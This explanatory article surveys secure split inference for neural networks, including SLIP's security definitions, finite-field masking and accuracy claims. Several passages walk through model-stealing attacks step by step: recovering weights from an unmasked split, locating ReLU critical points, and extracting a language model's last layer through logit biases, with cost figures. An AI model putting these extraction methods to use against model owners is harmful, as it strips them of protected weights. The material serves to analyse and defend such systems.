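# Provable security for neural-network inference split between trusted and untrusted machines, without loss of accuracy

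## Splitting a neural network between a trusted and an untrusted machine

In a hybrid inference protocol, a trusted and an untrusted machine each hold part of a neural network and jointly compute its output. (Inference means running a trained model on an input.) An attacker cannot enter the trusted machine but may, in the worst case, control the untrusted one completely. The goal is to give the untrusted machine most of the arithmetic while keeping something valuable, usually the model's weights or the user's input, secret from whoever operates it. The most ambitious protocols come with a mathematical proof of secrecy and still return exactly the output of the undivided model. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly at Microsoft, aims to achieve both for large language models.

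### Layers, and where the work is

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights that training has fixed, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP-SEC*, the companion paper that supplies SLIP's formal definitions, write this as

$$a_i = \sigma(W_i\,a_{i-1}), \qquad a_0 = x.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $a_i$ is the layer's output, whose entries are called activations. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

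The formula also covers image networks, because their convolutions, which slide a small filter across a picture, can be rewritten as matrix products (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024, *Slalom at the Carnival*). For transformers, the networks behind language models, the formula must also include the products inside the attention mechanism. These compare the pieces of the text (tokens) with one another and contain no weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from products with weight matrices, which contain the owner's parameters. The rest of a transformer consists of steps that take little computation, such as normalisation.

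Almost all the arithmetic is in the matrix products. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes $mn$ multiplications, while the nonlinear function afterwards is applied to only $m$ numbers. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, as its running example. One of the model's feed-forward matrices has 8,192 rows and 3,072 columns, so a single token requires about 25 million multiplications there, followed by 8,192 evaluations of the activation function.

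A count of multiplications is only a rough guide to the time an owner saves by handing over the matrix products. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured one layer of the language model BERT during training on a graphics processor (GPU). Matrix products made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, because the GPU multiplies so fast that fetching numbers from memory becomes the bottleneck. On a slow processor, the products take a larger share of the time. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) found that the nonlinear steps took about 1.5% of the computation when the image classifier VGG16 ran on a single processor thread. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) reports that when a language model writes text one token at a time, even the matrix products are limited mostly by memory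 speed. An owner who hands over the matrix products therefore benefits from the other machine's fast memory as much as from its fast arithmetic.

Refael and colleagues give the commercial reason for running part of a model on an untrusted machine. Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes its weights worth stealing, but running it in a secure cloud is expensive once demand grows. Servers outside the cloud, laptops and phones are cheaper, but the model's owner does not control them. In other cases, the trusted and untrusted processors are in the same computer, and the work is split for speed because the trusted processor is much slower than the GPU beside it.

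### Who must not learn what

SLIP is designed to keep a model's weights secret from the device that runs most of the model. The trusted party, called Charlie in the SLIP papers, keeps a small secret part of the weights, and the untrusted party, David, receives the exposed part. A rule called the partition determines which weights each party gets. Both parties receive the input $x$ and the output, so the user has no privacy from the device. That is often acceptable, because the device may well be the user's own. Zhou and colleagues study a variant in which a protected area inside the same phone or computer plays Charlie's role.

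That protected area is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor shields its memory and code even from the machine's owner and operating system. Intel's SGX and TDX and ARM's TrustZone are examples. A distant user can also verify what code an enclave is running, through a process called remote attestation. The processor signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, and the user checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key before sending any data. Enclaves are slow compared with GPUs, and some have little memory, which makes it hard to run the whole model inside one.

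Slalom uses an enclave to protect the input rather than the weights. A client sends private data to an enclave on a server that offers a model as a service. The enclave has the server's GPU, which the client does not trust, compute the matrix products. The weights are not secret from the server, since they may well belong to its operator. The intermediate values sent to the GPU need protection as well as the prompt, because Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy from those values when they were unprotected.

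Two-party computation needs no machine that both sides trust. The client has a private input, the server has private weights, and either could attack the other. The goal, as stated in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is for the client to learn only the final output and the server to learn nothing about the input. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) is a recent example that covers only the matrix products. Its security proof assumes that both parties follow every step.

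A guarantee for one of these settings does not carry over to another. Tramèr and Boneh define privacy of the input, privacy of the model and integrity (assurance that a wrong answer will not pass as a right one) as separate properties, and their comparison of methods shows that Slalom does not hide the model from the server. A model owner who wants to ship weights to customers' laptops without revealing them therefore cannot simply adopt Slalom, even though the arithmetic of the two protocols looks very similar.

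### What the attacker may do

An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but studies everything that passes through the untrusted machine. A malicious attacker may also send false messages to corrupt the output or provoke a reply that leaks information. Batan Arachchige and colleagues justify the honest-but-curious assumption by arguing that a service provider has a reputation to lose. That argument is plausible for a large company, but much less so for someone who has stolen a laptop.

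In SLIP, Refael and colleagues assume an attacker who, like a laptop thief, has unlimited physical access to the untrusted machine. The attacker also has full administrator rights and knows the model's architecture and the protocol, but can access the trusted machine only through ordinary queries. Their security theorem covers only honest-but-curious attackers, who follow the protocol while trying to learn secrets, even though an attacker with this much access could also deviate from it. Jain and colleagues later added a version of the protocol for malicious attackers.

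Every attacker can at least submit inputs and see outputs. Having only this ability is called black-box access, in contrast to white-box access, where the user can download the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that black-box access alone can be enough to copy some simple models. A hybrid protocol cannot remove this access without making the model useless, so it can at most guarantee that the untrusted machine gives the attacker nothing more.

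Many of these protocols compute in a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with results wrapping around at $p$. If $p = 7$, then $5 + 4 = 2$. Division by anything except zero still works, so ordinary algebra carries over. Adding a uniformly random number from the field to a secret hides the secret perfectly. This wouldn't work over all the real numbers, because one can't pick uniformly at random from them. Weights and activations are normally floating-point numbers, so they must first be converted to integers, and $p$ must be large enough that no genuine result wraps around.

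### The naive split and how it fails

Matrix multiplication is linear, and this makes it easy to divide. Write a layer's weights as a sum, $W = W^C + W^D$, with $W^C$ the secret part and $W^D$ the exposed part. Then $Wa = W^C a + W^D a$ for every vector $a$, so two machines can each compute one term. Refael and colleagues describe the simplest protocol that uses this fact, as a warning:

1. The trusted machine sends the activations $a_{i-1}$ to the untrusted one and computes $W_i^C a_{i-1}$ itself.
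2. The untrusted machine computes $W_i^D a_{i-1}$ and sends it back.
3. The trusted machine adds the two results and applies $\sigma$, which gives $a_i$.
4. Both machines move on to the next layer, with $a_i$ as its input.

The output is correct, and the untrusted machine can do most of the multiplications. If the secret part of an $m$ by $n$ matrix is a sum of only $k$ matrices, each a single column multiplied by a single row, the trusted machine does $k(m+n)$ multiplications and the untrusted machine does $mn$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $k = 50$, values that the SLIP paper uses in its estimate of the computation, the trusted machine does about 410,000 multiplications, which is 2.4% of the untrusted machine's 16.8 million.

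The secrecy is worthless, however. In step 1 the attacker reads the layer's input, and at the start of the next layer the attacker reads its output. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the consequence. Suppose the weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

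and $\sigma$ is ReLU. The attacker holds $W^D$ and wants $W^C$.

On the first query the activations $(1, 2)$ arrive at the untrusted machine. It returns $W^D a = (5, 8)$. The trusted machine adds its own $W^C a = (0, 4)$ and gets $(5, 12)$. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and $(5, 12)$ travels back in the clear as the next layer's input. On the second query the activations are $(2, 1)$ and the layer's output is $(7, 9)$. Writing the unknown weights as $w_{11}, w_{12}, w_{21}, w_{22}$, the attacker now has four equations:

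$$\begin{aligned} w_{11} + 2w_{12} &= 5, & \qquad w_{21} + 2w_{22} &= 12, \\ 2w_{11} + w_{12} &= 7, & \qquad 2w_{21} + w_{22} &= 9. \end{aligned}$$

The left pair gives $w_{11} = 3$ and $w_{12} = 1$, and the right pair gives $w_{21} = 2$ and $w_{22} = 5$. Two queries are therefore enough to recover all of $W$, and subtracting $W^D$ gives $W^C$, which defeats the split.

If ReLU had turned an output into zero, the attacker would have learned only that the sum was not positive, and would have needed another query for that row. Moving to a finite field would not prevent the attack, because the equations can be solved in the same way there. For a layer with $n$ inputs, the attacker needs $n$ input-output pairs whose inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore takes at least 4,096 pairs, but each run of the model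 supplies a pair for every split layer.

The method is older than hybrid inference. Tramèr and colleagues used it against logistic regression, a single-layer model with $d$ inputs and one output, and recovered its $d+1$ parameters from $d+1$ queries. In their tests this took 41 queries on average. A deep network is harder to copy from outside because its intermediate values stay hidden. The naive split reveals those values to the untrusted machine, so an attacker there can solve for each layer separately, as if it were a single-layer model.

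Real designs have come close to this mistake. In two-party computation, the nonlinear steps account for 75 to 90% of the delay, so some systems save time by showing the client the activations in a randomly shuffled order. Li and colleagues got around the shuffling by submitting the same prompt repeatedly, which produced almost identical vectors in different orders. They matched the entries by value and then solved the linear equations. The attack took 32,768 queries against the small language model Pythia-70m, at an estimated cost of under a dollar.

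They also recovered the weights of GPT-2. The raw copy had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original, but at most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.15. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers expect the recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow. Still, their attack had to overcome shuffling, and its inputs were nearly identical, which makes the equations sensitive to small numerical errors. An attacker on the naive split faces no shuffling and can choose varied inputs.

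Any repair of the naive split must meet three requirements. First, the trusted machine must replace $(1, 2)$ with a message that reveals nothing to the attacker but still lets the untrusted machine do useful work. Second, the exposed weights $W^D$, which the attacker holds before the first message arrives, must not allow a good guess at $W$, because then even perfectly secret messages would protect nothing. Third, hiding the activations must take less work than the matrix product it helps to hand over, since the trusted machine could always keep its secret by computing the whole layer alone.

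## What a security proof promises, and what queries alone reveal

The trusted machine must replace the activations $(1, 2)$ with a message that reveals nothing. Because the attacker already holds the exposed weights and sees the model's output, "nothing" needs a definition, which cryptographers give by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the attacker sits at the untrusted machine while the protocol runs and records everything there: the exposed weights, the input, the output and every message that arrives. This record is the attacker's view. In the ideal world there are no messages. An algorithm called a simulator gets only the information the designers permit, and produces a fake record from it. If nobody can tell the fake records from real ones, the messages leaked nothing beyond the permitted information, because the attacker could have learned just as much by running the simulator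 alone.

In the finite field with $p = 7$, the trusted machine can hide an activation of 5 by drawing a mask $r$ uniformly from 0 to 6 and sending $5 + r \bmod 7$. Each of the seven possible messages has probability 1/7, whatever the activation is. A simulator without access to the activation can therefore reproduce the message's distribution by drawing a number uniformly from 0 to 6. In the naive split, the message is the activation vector itself, which a simulator generally can't compute without the secret weights of the earlier layers.

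### How alike the records must be

In this example the real and simulated records have identical probability distributions, so no amount of computing power helps the attacker tell them apart. Cryptographers call such records perfectly indistinguishable.

Statistical indistinguishability allows a tiny difference between the distributions. The usual measure is the statistical distance

$$\Delta(X,Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \bigl|\Pr[X=v]-\Pr[Y=v]\bigr|,$$

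which is the largest advantage that any observer, however powerful, can have in telling $X$ from $Y$. Suppose the trusted machine adds its mask over the ordinary integers, without wrapping around, and draws $r$ uniformly from 0 to $R-1$. The secrets 0 and 5 then produce messages that differ only at the ends of the range, and the distance between them is $5/R$. With $R = 2^{40}$ that is less than one in 200 billion.

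Computational indistinguishability is weaker still, requiring only that no efficient algorithm can tell the records apart with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence of masks. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, but trying $2^{128}$ of them is infeasible in practice.

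Refael and colleagues prove SLIP secure with truly random masks, then say that a real system would use a pseudorandom generator. With that change, the proof still gives computational security, because anyone who broke the protocol could use the break to tell the generator's output from true randomness. Jain and colleagues' definition requires only computational indistinguishability, but they call their proof information-theoretic because it uses no hardness assumption. That label is correct as long as the masks are truly random.

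### The definitions in SLIP-SEC

Here $\Theta$ is the full model, $\Theta_C$ is the trusted party's secret part and $\Theta_D$ is the exposed part. In SLIP-SEC, a hybrid inference protocol $\Pi$ starts with each party holding the input $x$ and its own part of the model, possibly after a set-up phase. The parties then take turns sending messages over a channel that never loses or alters them. Each message is computed from the sender's own state and the messages exchanged so far. At the end, both parties output a value $\Pi(x)$, or the trusted party outputs $\perp$, meaning that it aborts.

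Jain and colleagues define four properties that such a protocol should have. One is integrity, which limits the chance that the trusted party accepts a wrong answer from a cheating partner. The other three are:

- Correctness: for every valid input $x$, if both parties follow the protocol, then $\Pi(x) = \Theta(x)$.
- Efficiency: the trusted party's computing time is at most $\epsilon$ times what it would need to run the whole model alone, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ as the suggested value.
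- Security: for every valid input $x$ there is a polynomial-time simulator that receives only $x$, $\Theta(x)$ and $\Theta_D$, and whose output is computationally indistinguishable from the untrusted party's real view.

A trusted party that runs the whole model itself is correct and secure, but not efficient. In SLIP's latency estimate for a simplified Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 layers split, the trusted side performs 1.5% of the operations. That is well under the 10% limit, but the estimate omits the work of preparing in advance the terms that cancel the masks.

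A protocol that hands all the weights to the untrusted party is correct and very efficient. It also meets the security definition, because the simulator receives $\Theta_D$, which is now the whole model. The definition therefore protects the secret part only from leaks through messages. A separate requirement, that the partition be safe, addresses whether the exposed part reveals the model.

In the earlier SLIP paper, Refael and colleagues defined security without mentioning a simulator. They required the untrusted party's view of the protocol to be computationally indistinguishable from its view when it queries the complete model as a black box. This has the same aim as a definition with a simulator, but black-box queries return outputs and no masked vectors, so the two views are easy to tell apart unless a simulator fills in the missing messages. Their proof does construct one. The 2024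 paper also made correctness part of the definition of a hybrid inference protocol. The 2025 version separates correctness from that definition, which allows the trusted party to abort when it catches a wrong answer.

### Testing the definition

Read literally, the 2025 security definition has a loophole because it lets the simulator be chosen after the model and the input are fixed. Such a simulator could have the secret weights written into its code and reproduce any message, so even the naive split would pass. Jain and colleagues plainly do not intend this. Requiring a single simulator that works for every model and every input closes the loophole. The simulator in their proof already meets this requirement, because it outputs uniformly random vectors of the right lengths whatever the weights are. The theorem therefore holds under the stronger definition too.

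The definition also covers only one query. A protocol that used the same mask every time would satisfy it, although an attacker could subtract two messages and learn the difference between two sets of activations. A usable definition has to compare records of many queries at once. Refael and colleagues do this in their 2024 proof, which allows several runs of the protocol and additional black-box queries. The extension to many queries is easy with fresh, independent masks, because the messages from a thousand runs are still independent uniform numbers.

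A laptop thief can also enter their own prompts, choosing each one after studying the messages from the last. A guarantee for each input separately doesn't obviously cover such adaptive choices. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020), a system for two-party inference, uses a stronger standard definition. It adds an algorithm called the environment, which supplies the parties' inputs, receives their outputs and tries to distinguish the real protocol from the ideal one. For every attacker, there must be a simulator that prevents every environment from reliably telling the two apart. One-time masks handle adaptive choices well because each new message is independent of everything the attacker has already seen.

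Designers usually prove security for small pieces, such as one layer, and then join them, but this composition causes more trouble. Rathee and colleagues join the pieces by describing the larger protocol as if a trusted helper carried out each one, and then replacing the helper with the actual sub-protocols. The method works only if the helper gives each party nothing that party shouldn't have. A one-layer protocol that returns the layer's activations to the untrusted party may be secure on its own, because the activations are its permitted output, but they are not a permitted output of the whole model.

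The end-to-end procedure in the 2024 SLIP paper has this problem. The trusted party masks the activations it sends between two split layers, but when the next layer is not split, it sends them unmasked so that the untrusted party can continue alone. If a single split layer has exposed layers on both sides, the untrusted party computes that layer's input itself and receives its output unmasked, so it can again write down the linear equations that defeated the naive split. With a longer run of split layers, it can't write down those equations directly, but it still gets black-box access to a small piece of the network instead of the whole. In general, no simulator could produce these activations from $x$, $\Theta(x)$ and $\Theta_D$. The protocol that Jain and colleagues analyse in 2025 avoids the problem by splitting every layer and masking every input except the first, which both parties already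 know.

### Learning nothing beyond the output, and still taking the model

Suppose the model is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a row of $d$ secret weights. An attacker who submits $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ receives $w_1$, and after $d$ such queries, one for each coordinate, has every weight. The protocol may still be perfectly secure, because its simulator is given the outputs of these queries, which are the weights themselves.

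Rathee and colleagues guarantee that the client learns nothing about the weights beyond what follows from the input and the output. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, observe that work on secure inference often implicitly assumes that inputs and outputs reveal little about the weights. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that SLIP does not stop anyone from reconstructing a model from its inputs and outputs. Under their theorem, any attack that steals the model through the protocol's messages could be turned into one that uses only queries and the exposed weights. The protection this gives the owner therefore depends on how hard it is to steal the model through queries.

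### Reading weights from the bends of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron (one row of a weight matrix, plus a constant called the bias, followed by ReLU) is either on or off, and the output changes at a constant rate until one switches. The rate jumps only where the value entering some neuron's ReLU passes through zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov call a network input where this happens a critical point, and use it to isolate one neuron from the others.

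Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which the attacker can evaluate but not inspect:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2 - 6) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1).$$

1. The attacker picks a line through the input space and measures the slope of $f$ at both ends. If the slopes differ, there is a bend in between, and repeatedly halving the interval locates it. Say the search ends at $(1, 3)$, where the first neuron's input is $3 + 3 - 6 = 0$.
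2. The attacker measures the slopes on either side of this point. Along $x_1$ the slope jumps from $-2$ to $4$, a change of 6. Along $x_2$ it jumps from $-5$ to $-3$, a change of 2. The second neuron is on throughout, so its contribution cancels.
3. The ratio $6:2$ equals $3:1$, which gives the first neuron's weights up to a common factor. Along the diagonal the slope changes by 8, the sum of 6 and 2, so the two weights have the same sign. The neuron's input is zero at $(1, 3)$, so on this scale its bias must be $-(3\cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3) = -6$.
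4. The attacker repeats this for the other neuron. What remains is a linear output layer, which a few more queries determine.

A positive common factor is harmless because the next layer's weights can absorb it, but a negative factor matters. For example, the neuron $-3x_1 - x_2 + 6$ bends at the same points as the real one but is on where the real one is off. In layers that are narrow enough, the attacker can determine the sign by finding inputs that push one neuron up or down without changing its neighbours, and seeing which push has no effect on the output. For other layers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try combinations of signs, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible combinations.

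For a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, computes its outputs and treats the second layer as the new first one. Because critical points from all layers turn up mixed together, the attacker runs the calculation on many points and keeps the answers that recur. Points from deeper layers mostly give answers that don't match.

The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied this way had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. Copying it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Their deepest network had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters. The attacker must know the architecture, submit arbitrary inputs and read outputs at full 64-bit precision.

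Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the search over signs. Starting from a critical point, they change the input slightly in a direction that affects the chosen neuron much more than the others. The change passes through the neuron to the output only on the side where the neuron is on, because ReLU blocks it on the other side. They repeat the test at 200 points per neuron and compare the results statistically because the other neurons add noise. They found the signs for an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. A search would have required trying up to $2^{256}$ sign combinations for each layer.

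The experiment behind this attack started from weights already known up to their signs, so it does not show that queries alone are enough, although Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that stealing certain models this way is feasible. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Navigating the Deep*, and add that the existing method for finding those weights failed in practice beyond the third layer. They traced the failure to systems with too few independent equations, and to deeper neurons whose answers recur and are therefore mistaken for neurons of the current layer. After fixing both problems, they ran what they describe as the first complete polynomial-time attack from queries to weights. Their networks had eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. On 73% of the input space, the copy's relative error was at most 0.036%.

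Attackers no longer need to know the architecture either. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find a layer's width by guessing, starting at one neuron and adding one at a time, and running part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is three neurons too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The attack took two and a half hours and nearly 14 million queries on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A second test, based on the signs, cut the time to 44 minutes. An owner therefore gains little from keeping the architecture of such a network secret.

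Other recent work extends extraction attacks to more kinds of networks and outputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks whose neurons scale down negative values, and its attack needs only the top few probability scores. It leaves open the case where the attacker sees only the winning label. Some label-only attacks on ordinary ReLU networks are said to run in polynomial time, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions this.

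Language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends to search for. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) gets round this for a common type of feed-forward block, which multiplies two branches together. In the simplest case the block computes $F(x) = \sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$, with secret weight vectors $g$ and $u$. The popular functions GELU and SiLU both satisfy $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$. Querying the block at $x$ and at $-x$ and adding the results therefore gives

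$$F(x) + F(-x) = (u\cdot x)\bigl(\sigma(g\cdot x) - \sigma(-g\cdot x)\bigr) = (u\cdot x)(g\cdot x),$$

and the smooth function has disappeared.

The attack applies to an isolated block when the attacker can choose its input and read its output. An ordinary user of a language model can do neither. The operator of the untrusted machine in the 2024 SLIP procedure comes closer to having this access, because that machine sends the trusted party the unmasked activations that enter a run of split layers and receives the unmasked activations that leave it. A malicious operator could freely choose the activations it sends.

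### The last layer of production language models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why the ReLU attacks do not carry over to complete language models. The inputs are tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. The activation functions are mostly not ReLU, and attention and normalisation complicate the algebra. The models are also far larger, and their interfaces return outputs with only a few digits of precision. The paper therefore attacks only the last layer.

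That layer multiplies a hidden vector of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ to get one score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. In the open model LLaMA-7B, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000, so the logit vectors have 32,000 entries but can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. Similarly, if $h$ were 2 and $l$ were 3, every logit vector would lie on the same plane in three-dimensional space.

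An attacker collects the logit vectors for more than $h$ random prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix. The number of independent directions in this matrix is $h$, the width of the model. The attacker counts them with a singular value decomposition, which also shows how strongly the matrix varies in each direction, so rounding noise is easy to discard. The same decomposition yields $WG$, where $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix and $G$ is an unknown $h$ by $h$ matrix, so the attacker has the last layer, but in an unknown coordinate system.

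Commercial interfaces did not return whole logit vectors. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

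gives the original logit $z_i$ relative to the reference. Four tokens per query eventually cover the whole vocabulary. The costs for five OpenAI models were as follows.

| Model | Width $h$ | Cost of finding $h$ | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
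| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The estimates are for matrices the researchers chose not to extract.

These were commercial models, but the stolen part was small. In LLaMA-7B, for example, the output matrix has 131 million entries, about 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

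A hybrid protocol could undo that protection by giving both parties the complete logit vector as output. An attacker whose exposed part of the model doesn't already include $W$ could then run the simplest version of the attack with a few thousand prompts, without using logit biases. The owner can limit the output by having the trusted party pick the next token and reveal only that token.

### Copying the behaviour, and the limits of defence

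An attacker may not need the weights, because distillation can train a new model to imitate the original's answers. Distillation doesn't depend on the architecture or on precise outputs, and the new model behaves similarly on typical inputs but isn't an exact copy. That may be bad enough for an owner who fears a cheap competitor. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs add to the threat from distillation.

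Refael and colleagues knew of no rigorous defence against theft by query in 2024 and called the problem a long-term research challenge. One obstacle is that a network's outputs can contain enough information to determine its weights. As Canales-Martínez and colleagues recount, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that complete knowledge of the outputs of a network with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions) determines its architecture and weights, up to trivial changes such as reordering neurons. Unless a defence for such a network restricts which outputs the attacker gets, it cannot be information-theoretic and must rely on the difficulty of computing the weights.

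Some hardness results exist, but they concern weaker attackers. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1993 that deciding whether a network of just three neurons fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attacker probably escapes this barrier because it chooses the inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention a result that deep networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as depth grows, but it applies to learners who see only statistical averages. They are pessimistic that neural networks can withstand chosen inputs, because cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that do, and ciphers are built to resist attack, while neural networks are trained to be accurate.

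Practical defences have a mixed record. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats a method of training networks to resist extraction. Query limits look more useful in hybrid inference than for a model that runs entirely on the customer's device, because the trusted party takes part in every run and can refuse. At 1,000 queries a day, the 3 million queries needed to extract the 100,480-parameter network would take about eight years. An attacker with many accounts or stolen devices could shorten that time, and distillation can use queries that look ordinary. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to the logits, though this makes the model somewhat less useful. A protocol that must return exactly the undivided model's output can't use that defence.

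## What "no loss of accuracy" means

Whether a hybrid protocol returns exactly the undivided model's output depends on which version of the model one compares it with. Phrases such as "no loss of accuracy" can stand for any of four claims:

- The output is identical, to the last bit, to that of the original floating-point model.
- The output is identical to that of an integer version of the model, which the owner makes by rounding weights and activations.
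- The protocol gets the same score as the original model on a benchmark.
- The output differs from the original model's by at most a small, known amount.

Bit-for-bit identity with the floating-point model is hard even to define, because floating-point addition rounds at every step, so the result depends on the order of the terms. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, $(2^{24}+1)+1$ gives $2^{24}$, while $2^{24}+(1+1)$ gives $2^{24}+2$. Two GPUs that add the same products in different orders can therefore compute different outputs for the same undivided model.

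Refael and colleagues claim that SLIP is exactly as accurate as ordinary inference on one device. They prove that the masks cancel exactly in integer arithmetic, so the protocol matches an integer version of the model, but they don't measure that version's accuracy. Jain and colleagues assume that weights and activations are already elements of a finite field, so their correctness theorem also concerns an integer model. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom is exact in the same sense, and they also measured how much the rounding lowers benchmark scores. Papers on encrypted inference can usually offer only similar benchmark scores, since many replace activation functions with polynomial approximations. SpliTEE has a bound on the error.

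Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence of equal outputs, because two classifiers can both be right on 71% of images and still disagree about many of them. Matching an integer model's outputs exactly is a much stronger result, and it is enough for an owner who already uses that model. For other owners, rounding to integers changes the model, and someone has to measure the effect.

### Why perfect masking needs a finite field

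The owner could avoid rounding by masking the floating-point activations directly, but no mask hides a real number perfectly. If the message $a + r$ had the same distribution for activations of 0 and 1, the mask $r$ would be as likely to fall between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on, but infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. A finite field avoids this problem because it has finitely many values. Any modulus would work, but the modulus is usually prime because the standard checks on the untrusted machine's answers work best in a field.

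Floating-point formats also contain finitely many numbers, but their addition rounds instead of wrapping around. Single precision keeps 24 significant bits. If the activation is 1 and the mask is $2^{24}$, the sum rounds to $2^{24}$, and subtracting the mask leaves 0. A mask just under 1,000 causes less rounding error, because neighbouring floating-point numbers there are only about 0.00006 apart, but it also hides less. Each time the mask doubles, the activation loses roughly one bit of precision. Masks of up to $2^{40}$, which made the leak negligible in the earlier example with ordinary integers, would erase a typical activation in single precision. Double precision, which has 53 significant bits, would keep about 13 bits after the binary point.

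SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, accepts this trade-off. It adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise $\eta$ to the activations $x$, and the enclave later subtracts $W\eta$. Its secrecy guarantee is differential privacy, where a parameter $\epsilon$ limits how well an attacker can tell two possible inputs apart. With $\epsilon = 1$, an attacker choosing between two equally likely tokens could be right up to 69% of the time. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the parameter grows to $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and 100 tokens it is 10, and an attacker choosing between two candidate prompts could, in the worst case, almost always be right.

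Even that figure covers only one of the many products the GPU computes for each prompt. Batan Arachchige and colleagues leave the others out of the guarantee because including them would require an overwhelming amount of noise. They rely instead on an experiment that trained a model to reconstruct prompts from the noisy values. The model recovered no more of a prompt than an unrelated prompt would have contained.

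They also derive a bound on the error that remains after the enclave subtracts the noise. For one row $w$ of the weight matrix, with $d$ entries, the error is at most

$$\gamma_d \sum_j |w_j|\bigl(|x_j| + |x_j+\eta_j| + |\eta_j|\bigr) + u\sum_j |w_j||x_j|,$$

apart from much smaller terms. Here $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $\gamma_d$ is approximately $d\,u$. Noise a thousand times larger than the activations makes this bound about two thousand times larger than the one for ordinary rounding.

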